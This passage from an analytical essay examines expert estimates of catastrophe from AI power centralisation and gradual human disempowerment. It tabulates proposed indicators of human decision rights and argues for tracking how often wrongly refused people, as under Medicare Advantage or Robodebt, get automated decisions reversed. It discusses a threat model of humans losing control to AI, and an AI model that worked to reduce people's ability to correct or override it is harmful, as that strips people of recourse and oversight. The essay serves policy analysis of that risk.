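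The experts thought practical, cost-effective measures would reduce the chance of a catastrophe from power centralisation to 11%, a reduction of about two fifths. They expected such measures to reduce the risk from competition between AI developers by well over half. One participant explained that the organisations building AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which makes their advantage hard to reverse. This suggests some concern about recovery, although the study did not collect estimates of a recovery rate.

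The ranking is weaker evidence about decision rights than the name "power centralisation" suggests. The definition combines concentrated power with an unfair distribution of benefits, so an expert who worried only about inequality could rate the risk highly. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion, or a global collapse of democracy. A $100 billion loss is less than half a percent of annual US output, and governments could recover from it fairly easily.

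The five-year limit also favours sudden dangers. Someone who expected people to lose influence slowly between 2030 and 2070 could reasonably give loss of human agency a low score, so its absence from the top five is weak evidence against gradual disempowerment.

### Measures that would separate the two harms

Kulveit and colleagues proposed a range of measures in January 2025. Nearly two years later, those that most directly concern decision rights are still the least developed.

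| Proposed measure | What exists in late 2026 | What it mainly tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | Official quarterly figures | Concentration of income |
| AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | No standard series; new international rules ask countries to list AI within software | Concentration of income |
| Major company decisions that AI mostly makes | Case studies, but no regular count | Decision rights |
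| AI spending without human supervision | No regular count | Decision rights |
| AI's share of widely read or watched content | Estimates of what AI produces, with little on what people read | Influence on beliefs |
| Close relationships between people and AI | Surveys, and studies of single products | Welfare and influence on beliefs |
| Complexity of laws | Word counts and readability scores | Decision rights, indirectly |
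| AI's role in courts, policy and security | Lists of government uses, with large gaps on security | Decision rights |
| How well votes and other democratic methods work | Academic studies that appear years later | Decision rights |

Even good figures on human influence would need a baseline to show a decline. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared American policy with public opinion on 1,779 questions between 1981 and 2002. They found that average citizens had almost no independent influence once the preferences of the rich and of organised interests were taken into account. Critics reply that average and rich Americans usually want the same thing, which makes their separate influence hard to estimate. If Gilens and Page are right, average citizens' influence was already low by 2002, so finding it low in 2026 would not show that AI had reduced it. Kulveit and colleagues also leave open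 how far influence can fall before people are unable to recover it.

A more direct indicator would be the share of harmful automated decisions that the people affected manage to reverse. Suppose two countries each use AI to decide 100,000 benefit claims a year. In the first, the system wrongly refuses 5,000 people, and 4,000 of them get the decision corrected. In the second, it wrongly refuses only 1,000, but none of them can get the decision corrected. Both countries end the year with 1,000 people wrongly refused, so the loss of welfare is equal if the mistakes are equally harmful and corrections come quickly. But the share reversed is 80% in the first country and zero in the second, where the people affected could do nothing if the system got worse.

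Appeal statistics alone can overstate how often people get wrong decisions reversed. In 2023, private insurers in the American Medicare Advantage programme refused all or part of 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance, according to the health research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those, or only about one in ten of all refusals. Many refusals may have been correct, and people made some of them without AI. To find the share of mistakes that people can reverse, independent reviewers would have to check a random sample of decisions, including unchallenged ones.

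Governments could start collecting such figures soon. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to report how many complaints they receive about their moderation decisions and how many decisions they reverse. A similar rule could cover automated decisions about benefits, loans, insurance and jobs.

People also need to be able to change the system that makes the mistakes. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI. It spread welfare recipients' yearly earnings evenly over the year and demanded money back from many whose income had been irregular. In March 2017, a tribunal ruled in one person's case that this method was unlawful. The government did not appeal, but it kept using the method on everyone else until November 2019, and later refunded about A$750 million. An indicator based on single cases would have counted the ruling as a success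 and missed the further 32 months it took to stop the scheme.
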